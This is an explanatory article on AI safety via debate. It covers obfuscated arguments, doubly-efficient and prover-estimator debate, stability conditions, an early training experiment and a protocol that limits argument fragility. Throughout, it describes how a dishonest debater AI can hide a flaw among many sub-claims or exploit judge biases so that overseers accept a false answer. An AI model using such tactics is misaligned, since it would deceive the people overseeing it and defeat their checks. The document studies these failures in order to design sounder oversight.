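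This scoring rule rewards honesty, but the reward is very small in a large argument. If one end point in 1,024 is false, Bob should give each a 99.9% chance of being true. If Alice gives each 99.99%, Bob's average advantage is only about 0.001, and it depends entirely on the one debate in 1,024 that reaches the false end point. Detecting such a small difference in training would take a great many debates.

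Bob also needs a way to say that the claims are connected. If he gives each of two claims a 50% chance of being true, he seems to imply a 25% chance that both are. Barnes and Christiano let him say instead that one claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that if it is true, the other is certainly false. This describes what he knows about Alice's argument, but doesn't help him show the judge which claim is false.

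A judge who distrusts every long argument that contains small doubts would reject obfuscated arguments, but also many honest ones. If an argument has 100 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. For the whole argument to be 90% likely, each step would have to be about 99.9% likely, and people can seldom be that sure of a step.

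### Why knowing the answer is not enough

An expert may know that a conclusion is wrong for reasons unrelated to the argument for it. Someone who has solved many physics problems may see the answer to the iceberg puzzle at once, using concepts that a layperson doesn't have. Those concepts may not help them find the mistake in an argument that takes a different approach. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many more answers than they could prove to a layperson, step by step, in a reasonable time.

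AI systems may have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that learns from its training data a quick way to solve a problem. The model might need only a few steps, but an argument that a person could check might be as long as the training data.

Recursive debate was meant to avoid writing out such an argument in full. Suppose the model's solution has 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can check. Writing it all out would take a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice could write the 1,000 original steps and expand only the one that Bob disputes, for a total of 2,000. But if Bob doesn't know which step to dispute, he has to check all of them, and most of the saving disappears.

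The problem also affects iterated amplification, another method for supervising AI systems, in which a person breaks a question into sub-questions and an AI answers them. The person may choose sub-questions that the AI cannot answer reliably. In reply to a reader, Barnes wrote that this can produce a wrong answer that is hard to distinguish from a right one without expanding the whole tree of sub-questions. So the problem comes from breaking questions down and does not require two debaters.

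### From PSPACE to MA

Debate can settle every question in PSPACE only if the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the debate about counting primes, a Bob with realistic computing power could not tell which half of a range of 10<sup>30</sup> numbers Alice had given a false count for. He would have to guess at each halving, and would probably end up on the wrong side of a claim that the judge can check.

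This is why Barnes and Christiano trust only conclusions in MA (Merlin-Arthur) when the debaters have realistic limits. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, sends one proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may use random numbers. If the true answer is "yes", some proof convinces Arthur with a probability of at least 2/3. If it is "no", no proof convinces him with a probability of more than 1/3. Arthur can make the chance of error arbitrarily small by repeating the check and taking a majority vote.

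Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that MA is much smaller than PSPACE. Settling a question in MA takes only one message and no opponent. In the idealised theory, each extra turn lets debate settle harder questions, but this relies on debaters always finding the right reply.

A debate could still help people check arguments too large to check alone. But Barnes and Christiano think those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training, and they believe many important decisions cannot be justified with arguments that small.

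### Why a turn limit makes matters worse

In Kovařík and Carey's examples of stalling, the honest debater knows the answer to a misleading argument and only needs enough turns to give it. Against an obfuscated argument, Bob also needs time to find the flaw. Suppose the rules let him return to the start and try another path, but allow only 50 exchanges. With five levels, he can reach at most ten of the 1,024 end points, so his chance of finding the flaw is about 1%. If the judge treats his failure as evidence that Alice is right, the limit helps her win.

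Raising the turn limit helps only if the argument does not also grow. Doubling the number of turns lets Bob try twice as many paths, but Alice can quadruple the number of end points by splitting each one into four sub-claims.

A turn limit can also hide that an argument never reaches anything the judge can check. In the discussion of *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a post about an alternative justification for debate, the author imagines two players arguing about 2 + 2. The honest player says 4 and breaks the sum into simpler ones, while the opponent says 5 and offers a different argument. When the honest player asks which step of the argument for 4 is wrong, the opponent replies that this argument may be huge and asks the same question about the argument for 5. With unlimited turns, the honest player could ask how long the opponent's argument is and eventually show that it doesn't end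 where promised. In a limited debate, the opponent can name a length so large that the debate ends before the honest player can show this.

Honest arguments may also be too long to finish. One commenter on the post pointed out that a debate with at most *N* levels works only if every question has an argument the judge can check within *N* levels, and thought this was presumably untrue. Another imagined speeches of 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes, with each debater needing twice as long to explain what was wrong with the previous speech. If speeches were limited to 30 minutes, the debater who needed 40 could not answer fully, and the 20-minute speech might win only because it came last.

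### Early replies

Barnes and Christiano suggest that if both arguments are short enough to write out in full, a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every step. The model would have to be very accurate. If it wrongly flagged one sound step in 10,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms in an honest argument of a million steps.

Bob could also try to start a debate about whether Alice's argument is suspicious. Barnes agreed with a reader that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that an expert's reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend. After solving many similar problems, a physicist might feel that one approach is clean and another makes things messy. That feeling may be reliable even if the physicist can't prove it to a layperson. Showing that Alice's argument differs from the way she reached her belief isn't enough either, because an honest debater may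 have reached its belief by intuition and still have to construct a longer argument for the judge.

A more cautious reply is to accept only arguments that are small or robust. If an argument is small, the debaters can search all of it. A robust argument can be large, but its conclusion remains true unless many of its steps are false. Suppose the conclusion can be false only if at least 10% of the steps are false. If it is false, a judge who checks 44 random steps has about a 99% chance of finding a false one, whether the argument has a thousand steps or a billion.

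The weakness of this reply is that many honest arguments are fragile. In the physics debates, a mistake in any one of many steps could overturn even a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed a protocol in which Bob no longer has to locate the flaw, but it still rejects true arguments that are fragile, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones.

Barnes and Christiano suggest two other ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or find reasons to trust what a model has learned from its training data without asking it to prove each answer. The second approach would cover knowledge that comes from recognising patterns, but researchers would have to rely on the model in cases that debate could not check.

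*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* tries to justify debate without assuming that every correct answer has a complete tree of sub-claims. It defines a "defeater" as an explanation of why a proposal is bad and assumes that every bad argument has one. Because a defeater can itself be misleading, the post also assumes that every bad defeater has a defeater of its own. The judge could then accept a convincing argument if nobody defeats it.

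In the proposed game, the judge assesses each reply as it comes. A debater gains 1 point for a convincing defeater, and the opponent loses 2. In the post's example, a person has found $100 and one AI suggests buying a kitten. The other AI objects that the person may have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for colleagues instead. This convinces the judge, but the first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. This also convinces the judge, and the other AI concedes. Each AI has gained 1 point and lost 2.

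The larger penalty is meant to stop debaters from lying in the hope of having the last word. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending right after a lie, and the opponent refutes the lie otherwise. On average, the liar gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points if the penalty is 1, but loses 0.8 points if it is 2.

But the penalty can also discourage an honest debater from pointing out a lie. If a dishonest reply has more than a 50% chance of convincing the judge, the honest debater does better by conceding. The author later accepted that if liars can always find a convincing reply, the judge cannot tell an honest outcome from a dishonest one. The proposal would then depend on lies being harder to find than honest replies during training, which the post doesn't show.

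Obfuscated arguments raise a further difficulty because they may have a defeater that neither debater can find. The post claims only that its method would work for questions like those in NP, where a correct answer has a short explanation. One commenter thought obfuscation would probably prevent debate from going beyond NP even if the debaters could instantly solve certain hard problems.

How much this matters depends on how often a dishonest debater can hide a flaw so well. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that the chance of error has to be spread over many end points. This is easy with prime factors but may often be difficult, and researchers may be able to recognise when it is difficult. The reply was that milder versions are common, such as when someone asks for the best option and more searching would find a better one. In most such cases, Bob can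 win if he has more computing power than Alice, so researchers could test an answer by changing which debater has more. Searching for a prime factor is different because the gap between finding nothing and finding the factor is very wide. Debate would be safer if such gaps occurred only in problems with some other feature that Bob could exploit, but nobody in the discussion could show that they do.

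## Can an honest debater answer a split argument without more computing power?

An obfuscated argument works because Alice chooses how to split her claim, and Bob may need far more computing power to find the flaw than she needs to hide it. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed two protocols to deal with this. The rules of doubly-efficient debate set how the argument splits into steps, while prover-estimator debate lets Alice choose the split but allows Bob to win without finding the flaw.

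### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* is about tasks such as drafting a contract, where every passage has to be right because one misplaced comma can cost millions. Experts can't read every contract a model writes during training. "Doubly efficient" means an honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less time than that.

The debate starts from fixed instructions for solving the problem. Some steps are mechanical, and others call for human judgement, such as deciding whether a clause is ambiguous. In a step challenge, Alice writes out every step, and Bob follows the same instructions so that he can point to a step she got wrong. If that step calls for human judgement, the judge asks a person.

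If the instructions take *T* steps to follow, then by the theorem an honest debater always wins with work proportional to *T* log *T*, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. For a million steps, *T* log *T* is about 20 million. The judge needs the same number of human judgements however large *T* is, and the rest of its work grows with the logarithm of *T*.

Unlimited computing power doesn't help the dishonest debater, because an honest Bob can find any wrong step by redoing the computation, and an honest Alice makes no wrong steps.

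Alice also can't exhaust Bob's computing power by splitting her argument more finely, because the instructions fix the steps. If the question is whether RSA-2048 is prime and the instructions are to run a standard test, Alice can't split her argument into a thousand claims that the number has no factor in a particular range, since the test contains no such steps. To reach the wrong answer, she has to misreport a step of the test, and Bob finds that step by running the test himself.

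In another version, Alice first proposes a solution, and the instructions describe how to check it. The theorem then counts the work of checking the solution but not the work of finding it.

During training, the debaters use what they have learned about people to predict human judgements. Only the judge consults real people, so the number of human judgements per debate does not grow as tasks get longer. After training, the debate continues without human feedback, and the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob points to a flaw.

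### When people disagree

The basic theorem assumes that a question always gets the same answer, but real people often disagree. A second theorem covers noisy judgement by having Alice state a probability for each step.

Suppose a researcher wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice says there is a 75% chance that a person would see such a flaw in a particular study. A copy of each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole-number part. If the numbers are 0.8 and 0.6, the result is 0.4, which is below 0.75, so Alice records a flaw and leaves the study out. The result is random as long as one of the copies is honest, so the other debater can't control it.

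Bob can stop the debate if he thinks 75% is wrong. The judge then collects many human judgements of the study, and Alice wins if the share that report a flaw is close enough to 75%. If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts the final result of the computation.

This lets small errors add up. Each of Alice's probabilities could be wrong by too little for the judge to detect, and together the errors could change the answer. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be *K*-Lipschitz. This means that if the probability of a "yes" changes by at most *δ* for every human judgement, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than *K* times *δ*.

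For example, suppose the final answer is "yes" if most of 1,001 judgements are "yes", and each has a 90% chance of being "yes". Every probability would have to fall by more than 40 percentage points before "no" became the likelier answer, and *K* is below 2.5. Now suppose the final answer is "yes" only if all 1,001 judgements are, and each is certain to be. Lowering every probability to 99.9% would lower the chance of a final "yes" to about 37%, and *K* is about 1,000.

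When judgement is noisy, the honest debater's work is proportional to *K*<sup>2</sup>*T* log *T*, where *T* is the number of steps, and the judge needs a number of human judgements proportional to *K*<sup>2</sup>. If *K* is as large as the square root of *T*, the number of judgements grows as fast as *T*, so the debate no longer saves human time. The honest debater wins at least three times in five, and taking the majority result of repeated debates makes the verdict more reliable.

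A constant number of judgements can still be very large. Under the published rules with *K* = 1, the judge compares Alice's probability with the human one to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million human judgements. The theorem describes how the required work grows, but it isn't a practical estimate of the human labour needed. The researchers also verified a version of the theorem with different constants in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

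### The cost of writing everything out

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up recursion, so Alice has to write out an argument that a person could check in full. If a solution has 1,000 steps that each expand into 1,000 more, she has to write all million smaller steps, and Bob has to check them.

Some arguments may be too long to write out. A very capable AI system might solve a problem in polynomial time by a method that has no polynomial-length explanation a human could check. The paper leaves open whether another protocol could handle such cases while keeping the honest debater's work manageable.

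The theorem also assumes that debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question. It allows for random disagreement between people, but not for a set of questions on which human judgement is wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to recursion in 2025 with prover-estimator debate, which gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice is the prover, who answers the question and defends her answer. Bob is the estimator, who only gives probabilities. After Bob has estimated the probability that the main claim is true, each round works as follows:

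1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* sub-claims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims, which also determines a probability for each one.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The chosen sub-claim becomes the current claim, and the next round begins.

At the last level, the judge decides the remaining claim directly. In earlier recursive debates, Bob chose which sub-claim to dispute, so he had to know where the flaw was. Here Alice chooses, and she has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities.

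Bob loses whatever points Alice gains. Alice first gets points in proportion to the probability Bob assigns to her answer. In each later round, Bob's new estimates imply a probability for the current claim. If this differs from his earlier probability for the claim and Alice named the right direction, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If she named the wrong direction, she loses that many points. In the final round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new estimates.

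Suppose Alice honestly defends the claim that a medicine works, which holds if at least two of three studies are sound. All three are sound. The points at stake start at 0.444, then rise to 0.667 when Alice names the studies and to 1 when the judge checks one of them. Each stake is 1.5 times the one before, for reasons explained below.

Bob dishonestly gives the claim a probability of 40%, so Alice gets 0.4 × 0.444, or about 0.178. She says that 40% is too low and names the three studies. Bob can stay consistent by saying there is a 60% chance that exactly two of them are unsound, with every pair equally likely. Each study then has a 60% chance of being sound, and the claim's probability is still 40%. Alice gains nothing in this round. She then picks a study and says that 60% is too low. The judge finds the study sound, and Alice gains 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

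Bob could instead admit that all three studies are sound. His estimates would then imply a 100% probability for the claim he had put at 40%, and Alice would gain 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.4 immediately. The table compares her average score in each case.

| Bob's estimates | Start | Studies named | Judge's check | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the claim and for each study | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0.444 |
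| 40% for the claim, 60% for each study | 0.178 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.578 |
| 40% for the claim, 100% for each study | 0.178 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.578 |

Bob loses least by telling the truth from the start. The stakes grow each round so that an honest Alice who exposes a false estimate gains more than she lost from it.

### Why Bob doesn't have to find the flaw

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into four sub-claims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the earlier rules, Bob would have to guess. Here he can give the main claim a probability of 0% and each sub-claim 75%, and say that exactly one of the four is false.

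These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing at the start or when she names the sub-claims. If she picks a sub-claim and says 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 in three cases out of four and loses 0.75 in the other, for an average of zero. She also averages zero if she says 75% is too high.

The same reasoning applies to a larger argument. With five levels and one false end point in 1,024, Bob gives the last claim a probability of 1,023 in 1,024. The claim is nearly always true, but Alice gains almost nothing if it is true and loses almost a full point if it is false.

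The general proof shows that Bob always has estimates available that Alice cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. It starts with estimates that treat every combination of answers as equally likely. Each time Alice has a way to profit from the estimates, an adjustment reduces her advantage. Only a limited number of adjustments are necessary, so a Bob of limited size can carry out the resulting strategy. Each adjustment requires knowing the true answers, though, so nobody can find the strategy this way, and training still has to find a suitable Bob.

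The bound on Bob's size is proportional to *q* × 2<sup>3*q*</sup> × *n* × *d*<sup>2</sup> / *η*<sup>2</sup>, where *n* is the length of the question, *d* is the depth and *η* is the extra score Bob can tolerate Alice getting. Each use of Alice's own abilities counts as a single operation, so the bound does not depend on how hard her sub-claims are to settle.

However, the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup> grows quickly with the number of sub-claims, from 512 for three to 4,096 for four and more than a billion for ten. Bob's computing power is therefore comparable to Alice's only if the rules keep that number small. Without such a limit, she might still overwhelm him by splitting each claim into more parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this much computing power is enough for Bob, but they don't know whether he needs that much.

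Bob also needs to know roughly what Alice knows. A commenter on the protocol's announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the debaters should be similar, for instance two copies of one model, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or context. If Alice is a stronger model, he expects her to find arguments that Bob can't answer. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't have this weakness, because it works against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

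Another commenter asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as rating every negative-sounding claim as improbable. Alice could choose her sub-claims to exploit this bias. Irving agreed that this is a serious problem, because such a bias could lead to the wrong answer even if people checked every part of the argument.

### The stability condition

An honest Alice can be sure of a good score only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the sub-claims cause only limited errors in the conclusion. Suppose Bob's probability of being wrong about any one sub-claim is at most *ε*. The argument is *ρ*-stable if his probability of being wrong about the conclusion is at most *ρ* times *ε*, for every *ε* and however his errors depend on each other. This *ρ* is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, and a higher value means a more fragile argument.

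Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most published studies support a medicine. If two thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of those would have to be flawed to remove the majority. If that quarter is chosen at random, each supporting study has a 25% chance of being flawed, but the conclusion is always overturned. A 25% error about each study can therefore become a 100% error about the conclusion, so *ρ* is 4.

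In the example with three sound studies, *ρ* is only 1.5, so the stakes grew by that factor each round. A proof with 100 steps has a *ρ* of 100, because each step could have only a 1% chance of containing an error even when the proof is certain to contain one somewhere.

Bob can exploit a fragile argument even when it is correct. Suppose Alice defends a true claim with a proof of 100 correct steps, with the same stakes as before. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0% and each step 99%, and says that exactly one step is false. His estimates are consistent, so Alice scores nothing until the judge checks a step, and then she gains only 0.01. In the example with three studies, she was guaranteed at least 0.444. A liar would score zero on average, so the protocol barely distinguishes her correct proof from an obfuscated argument.

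Setting *ρ* to 100 in the rules would guarantee an honest Alice a positive score, but the guaranteed amount would be only 1/100<sup>2</sup>, or 0.0001, which would be very hard to detect in training.

Alice can make an argument more stable by finding several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and relying on a majority of them. For example, a programmer could supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if Bob doubts any single test. But the protocol does not check that the evidence is independent. If three tests share one hidden mistake, their agreement makes a false claim look well supported. Developers who use this method have to establish independence some other way, or a dishonest Alice could benefit.

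Mathematical proofs may need separate treatment, because a mistake in any one step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, so that a program can check them, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

### The theorem and its guarantee

A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version. The completeness half of the corrected theorem applies when an honest Alice can correctly answer every sub-claim she raises and her argument is *ρ*-stable. She can then get an average score of at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> against any Bob, however much computing power he has.

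Soundness limits the average score of a dishonest Alice. For any strategy she uses, some Bob within the size bound keeps that score to at most *P*/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> + *η*, where *P* is the proportion of questions she answers correctly. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or unanswerable. An honest debater may go unrewarded if her argument is fragile, but a dishonest one can't use fragility to raise her average score above this bound.

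With *ρ* = 1.5 and five levels, an honest Alice scores at least 0.088. If she answers only 60% of questions correctly, Bob can hold her to about 0.053 plus *η*. If Bob had to guess the false branch among four at each level, as in an ordinary recursive debate, the honest side's advantage would be only about 0.001. The 0.088 guarantee depends on stability, because if all four sub-claims had to be true at every level, *ρ* would be 4 and an honest Alice's guaranteed score would fall to about 0.0002.

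Soundness holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still profit from some wrong answers, and a good score in one debate does not prove that her answer is right. But if Bob plays well, an average score close to the maximum over a whole training run means that she answers nearly all the questions correctly. If the debaters can't find stable arguments they know how to defend, her average should fall below a known threshold, and the developers can see that training has failed.

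Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response, whereas Irving and colleagues had hoped for honesty at any Nash equilibrium. Alice must commit first because Bob's strategy in the proof is designed for one particular Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that he has time to adapt.

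At such an equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5*ε*, where *ε* is a small tolerance that the developer chooses. For *ε* = 1%, this probability is more than 95%. But with *ρ* = 1.5 and five levels, for all but about one question in 1,100, the debaters must have an argument that they can answer. They must have a stable argument equally often. The main theorem is more general, since its soundness half needs neither condition.

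All these guarantees concern whether Alice's answers are correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) found in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that ensuring correct verdicts does not control everything else a transcript conveys.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who, with Christiano, reported the obfuscated arguments problem, praised the technical work but wrote that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation*, a bit misleading. The 2026 revision keeps the title, but its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

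Barnes's objection concerns completeness. In her view, the problem was always how to tell certain honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones, and she thinks the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. One of them was a proof that a primality test works. The debaters can check its lemmas quickly using mathematical concepts they already have, but the proof is not stable because it fails if any step is wrong.

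Barnes suggested that the problem might rarely arise in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because most things debaters know can be supported by a short, stable argument. She thought counterexamples were easy to find but might be rare. She also said the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. She saw hope, too, in a protocol that could detect when debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. Such a protocol could accept some long and fragile arguments that prover-estimator debate can't reward.

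Irving replied that he agreed. He and Brown-Cohen had already written in the announcement that their work does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Irving added that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and that he hoped to see more studies with people and datasets designed to look for them. Barnes wanted those studies to use well-trained judges and to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, instead of whether it beats another method by a statistically significant margin.

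Jacob Pfau proposed a dataset for measuring how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and a judge who could not see the proof would decide whether it uses another specified theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau thought it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate. The dataset would test the protocol on the kind of judgement researchers use when advising each other.

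### A first test with language models

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) appears to be the only published test of prover-estimator debate so far. Guan and Hou trained small language models to debate multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. Both debaters started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and larger AI models acted as the judge. They trained the debaters for up to 100 rounds, updating Bob in every round and Alice in every fifth, following the recommendation that Bob should adapt faster.

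Neither debater clearly learned its role. Bob's accuracy fluctuated around 60%. Alice's average score was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters also failed to improve steadily, although training the largest for 120 rounds took four days. In one debate between the three-billion-parameter models, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob's estimates stayed near 50% even though he could read the passage.

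Guan and Hou argue that a protocol can reward honesty in theory without giving models a signal they can learn from. They do not think the result refutes the theory. They consider the failure structural and not just a matter of scale, but also list small models and limited computing power among its likely causes. A model that can't break a claim into relevant parts doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so the experiment provides little evidence about what more capable debaters would learn.

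Guan and Hou also departed from the protocol by training Bob to match the judge's answers to the sub-claims, instead of giving him the opposite of Alice's score. In the situations debate is meant for, nobody would have reliable answers to most of those sub-claims.

The experiment also did not test whether the protocol protects Bob from a hidden flaw. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computation and constructed no obfuscated arguments. They recommend first making the judge's answers reliable, then training Bob on well-formed sub-claims until his probabilities are accurate, and only then trying long arguments with hidden flaws.

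## Can the rules limit how much hangs on a single sub-argument?

A flaw is hardest to find in an argument where one false sub-claim among many can overturn the conclusion. In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a protocol that forbids such arguments.

The rules fix the depth *d*, the width *q*, the aggregation rule and a fragility limit *ρ* in advance. Alice answers the question, and each round then works as follows:

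1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* sub-claims and says whether each is true. She loses if the aggregation rule does not turn these answers into the one she has already given for the claim.
2. Bob calculates how fragile the split is. If the result is above *ρ*, Alice loses.
3. Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and it becomes the current claim.

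After *d* rounds the judge decides the remaining claim. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer.

### Calculating fragility

Li and colleagues measure fragility by fractional block sensitivity, which also determines the score an honest Alice can guarantee in prover-estimator debate. Suppose Alice claims that Alaska is a good choice for a holiday. The aggregation rule requires that the roads are open and that at least two of three other sub-claims are true: the flights are cheap, the weather is mild and the hotels have rooms. Alice says all four sub-claims are true.

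A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing all of Alice's answers to them would reverse her conclusion. "The roads are open" is a sensitive block by itself. Any two of the other three sub-claims also form one, but no single one of them does. Larger sensitive blocks exist, but they don't affect the result here.

To calculate the fragility, give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*<sub>*B*</sub> of zero or more. For each sub-claim, the weights of all the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible:

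maximise Σ<sub>*B*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub>, where Σ<sub>*B* containing *i*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub> ≤ 1 for every sub-claim *i*.

In the Alaska example, the roads get a weight of 1 and each of the three pairs gets ½. The sub-claim about flights belongs to two pairs, so its weights add up to 1, and the same is true of weather and hotels. The total is 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5. The measure is called "fractional" because the weights can be fractions. *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2013) explains that whole-number weights would give the largest number of sensitive blocks, no two of which share a member. In this example that number is 2, from the roads and one pair.

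Every problem of this kind, called a linear program, has a matching problem called its dual. In the dual, each sub-claim *i* gets a weight *t*<sub>*i*</sub> of zero or more, every sensitive block must contain a total weight of at least 1, and the aim is to make the overall total as small as possible:

minimise Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub>, where Σ<sub>*i* in *B*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

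The sub-claim about roads now gets 1 and the other three get ½ each, which again adds up to 2.5. The two problems always have the same answer.

Bob uses the dual because he can also use it to choose a sub-claim. He picks each one with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, which is 40% for the roads and 20% for each of the other three. If Alice is wrong only about the roads, or only about two of the others, he picks a false answer 40% of the time. If he chose evenly among the four, he would find a false answer about the roads only 25% of the time.

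The fragility depends on Alice's answers as well as on the aggregation rule. Suppose all *n* sub-claims must be true for the claim to hold. If Alice says they are all true, each one is a sensitive block by itself, and *ρ* is *n*. If she says only sub-claim 7 is false, it is the only sensitive block, so *ρ* is 1 and Bob always picks it.

The calculation takes one line for a simple rule such as a majority vote, but it may be long for a complicated rule unless the number of sub-claims, *q*, is small, because there can be up to 2<sup>*q*</sup> − 1 sensitive blocks.

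### The literature survey

In Li and colleagues' survey of 99 papers, a majority must be correct and support a statistical assumption. Suppose Alice says that 66 qualify. The majority is lost only if at least 17 of them fail, so Bob gives each a weight of 1/17, and *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9. Without rounding up to whole papers, a two-thirds share gives 4, as in the example about a medicine.

If Alice's conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 papers don't qualify. Bob therefore has at least a 26% chance of picking one of them, even though he has read none of the papers.

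If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers qualify, a single error would overturn her majority. Each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself, so *ρ* is 50, and Bob might have only a one in 50 chance of finding the error. If the rules limit *ρ* to 4, he wins by showing that the split is too fragile.

### Why Bob catches false answers

Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's answer to the original question is false, she loses a run of the debate with probability at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>, whatever strategy she uses.

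Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false. Correcting all her false answers to the sub-claims would change the aggregation rule's output from her answer to the right one, so those false answers form a sensitive block. Bob's weights within that block add up to at least 1, and all his weights together to at most *ρ*, so he picks a false answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*. Alice must then defend that answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. After *d* rounds, she is still defending a false answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>, in which case the judge contradicts her. Breaking a rule earlier doesn't help her, because she would lose at once.

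With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, Bob catches a false answer in at least one run out of 64. That is too rare to rely on a single run, so developers would run the debate many times. After 191 runs, in which the judge decides 191 claims, Bob has a 95% chance of having caught Alice at least once. If each claim instead depended on 99 sub-claims that all had to be true, his chance of catching her in a single three-level run could be as low as one in 970,299. In that case, a 95% chance would take about 2.9 million runs, which is more work than checking all 970,299 end points once.

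An honest Alice wins every run if she can answer every sub-claim, she can find splits that stay within the limit, and the judge makes no mistakes. Under those conditions, a single loss is enough to reject her answer. But if the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true end points, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 191 runs about 85% of the time. Developers could count losses instead, but a false answer might lose only 1.6% of runs, which is hard to distinguish from the 1% that an honest Alice would lose. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming an oracle that is always right.

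Bob has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her sub-claims, do a calculation and choose at random. This requires no knowledge of holidays or statistics, and the judge could do it all with a computer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows more generally that any debate in which the honest opponent needs only modest computing power can become a protocol with a single AI and the same guarantees.

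Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, designed protocols that use a single AI, because they doubt that two debaters would have equal abilities or that one would be truthful. Their judge checks a sample of the human judgements on which a computation depends. This works if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small fraction of those judgements change.

Li and colleagues show that a robust rule always has low fractional block sensitivity, and that Bob can sometimes do better than sampling evenly. In the literature survey, weights of 1/17 on all 99 papers would add up to 5.8, but Bob gets the total down to 3.9 by ignoring the 33 papers that Alice doesn't rely on. The two methods also suit different tasks. Chen and colleagues need a complete description of the computation in advance, while Li and colleagues let Alice choose her sub-claims during the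 debate.

### Regrouping a fragile argument

Alice can stay within a limit on *ρ* by rearranging the same argument. Li and colleagues do not give the example below, but it follows from their definitions.

Suppose the limit is *ρ* = 2 and Alice's conclusion holds only if 1,024 steps are all true. If she presents the steps together, *ρ* is 1,024 and Bob wins. She can instead offer two sub-claims, that steps 1 to 512 are true and that steps 513 to 1,024 are true. Now *ρ* is 2, which the limit allows. Whichever half Bob picks, she splits it in half again, and after ten levels one step remains.

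Every split passes Bob's check. But if exactly one step is false, at each level he has a one in two chance of picking the half that contains it, so he reaches the false step in one of every 1,024 runs on average. That is no better than picking a step at random from the full list. A 95% chance of catching Alice would take 3,067 runs, three times as many judgements as checking every step.

A rule from Kulkarni and Tal shows why regrouping doesn't make an argument less fragile. When each sub-claim splits up in the same way, the fractional block sensitivity of the whole is at most the product of the values at each level. It equals the product when every step must be true and every step is claimed to be true.

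| Levels | Sub-claims at each level | *ρ* at each level | *ρ* for the whole argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1,024 |
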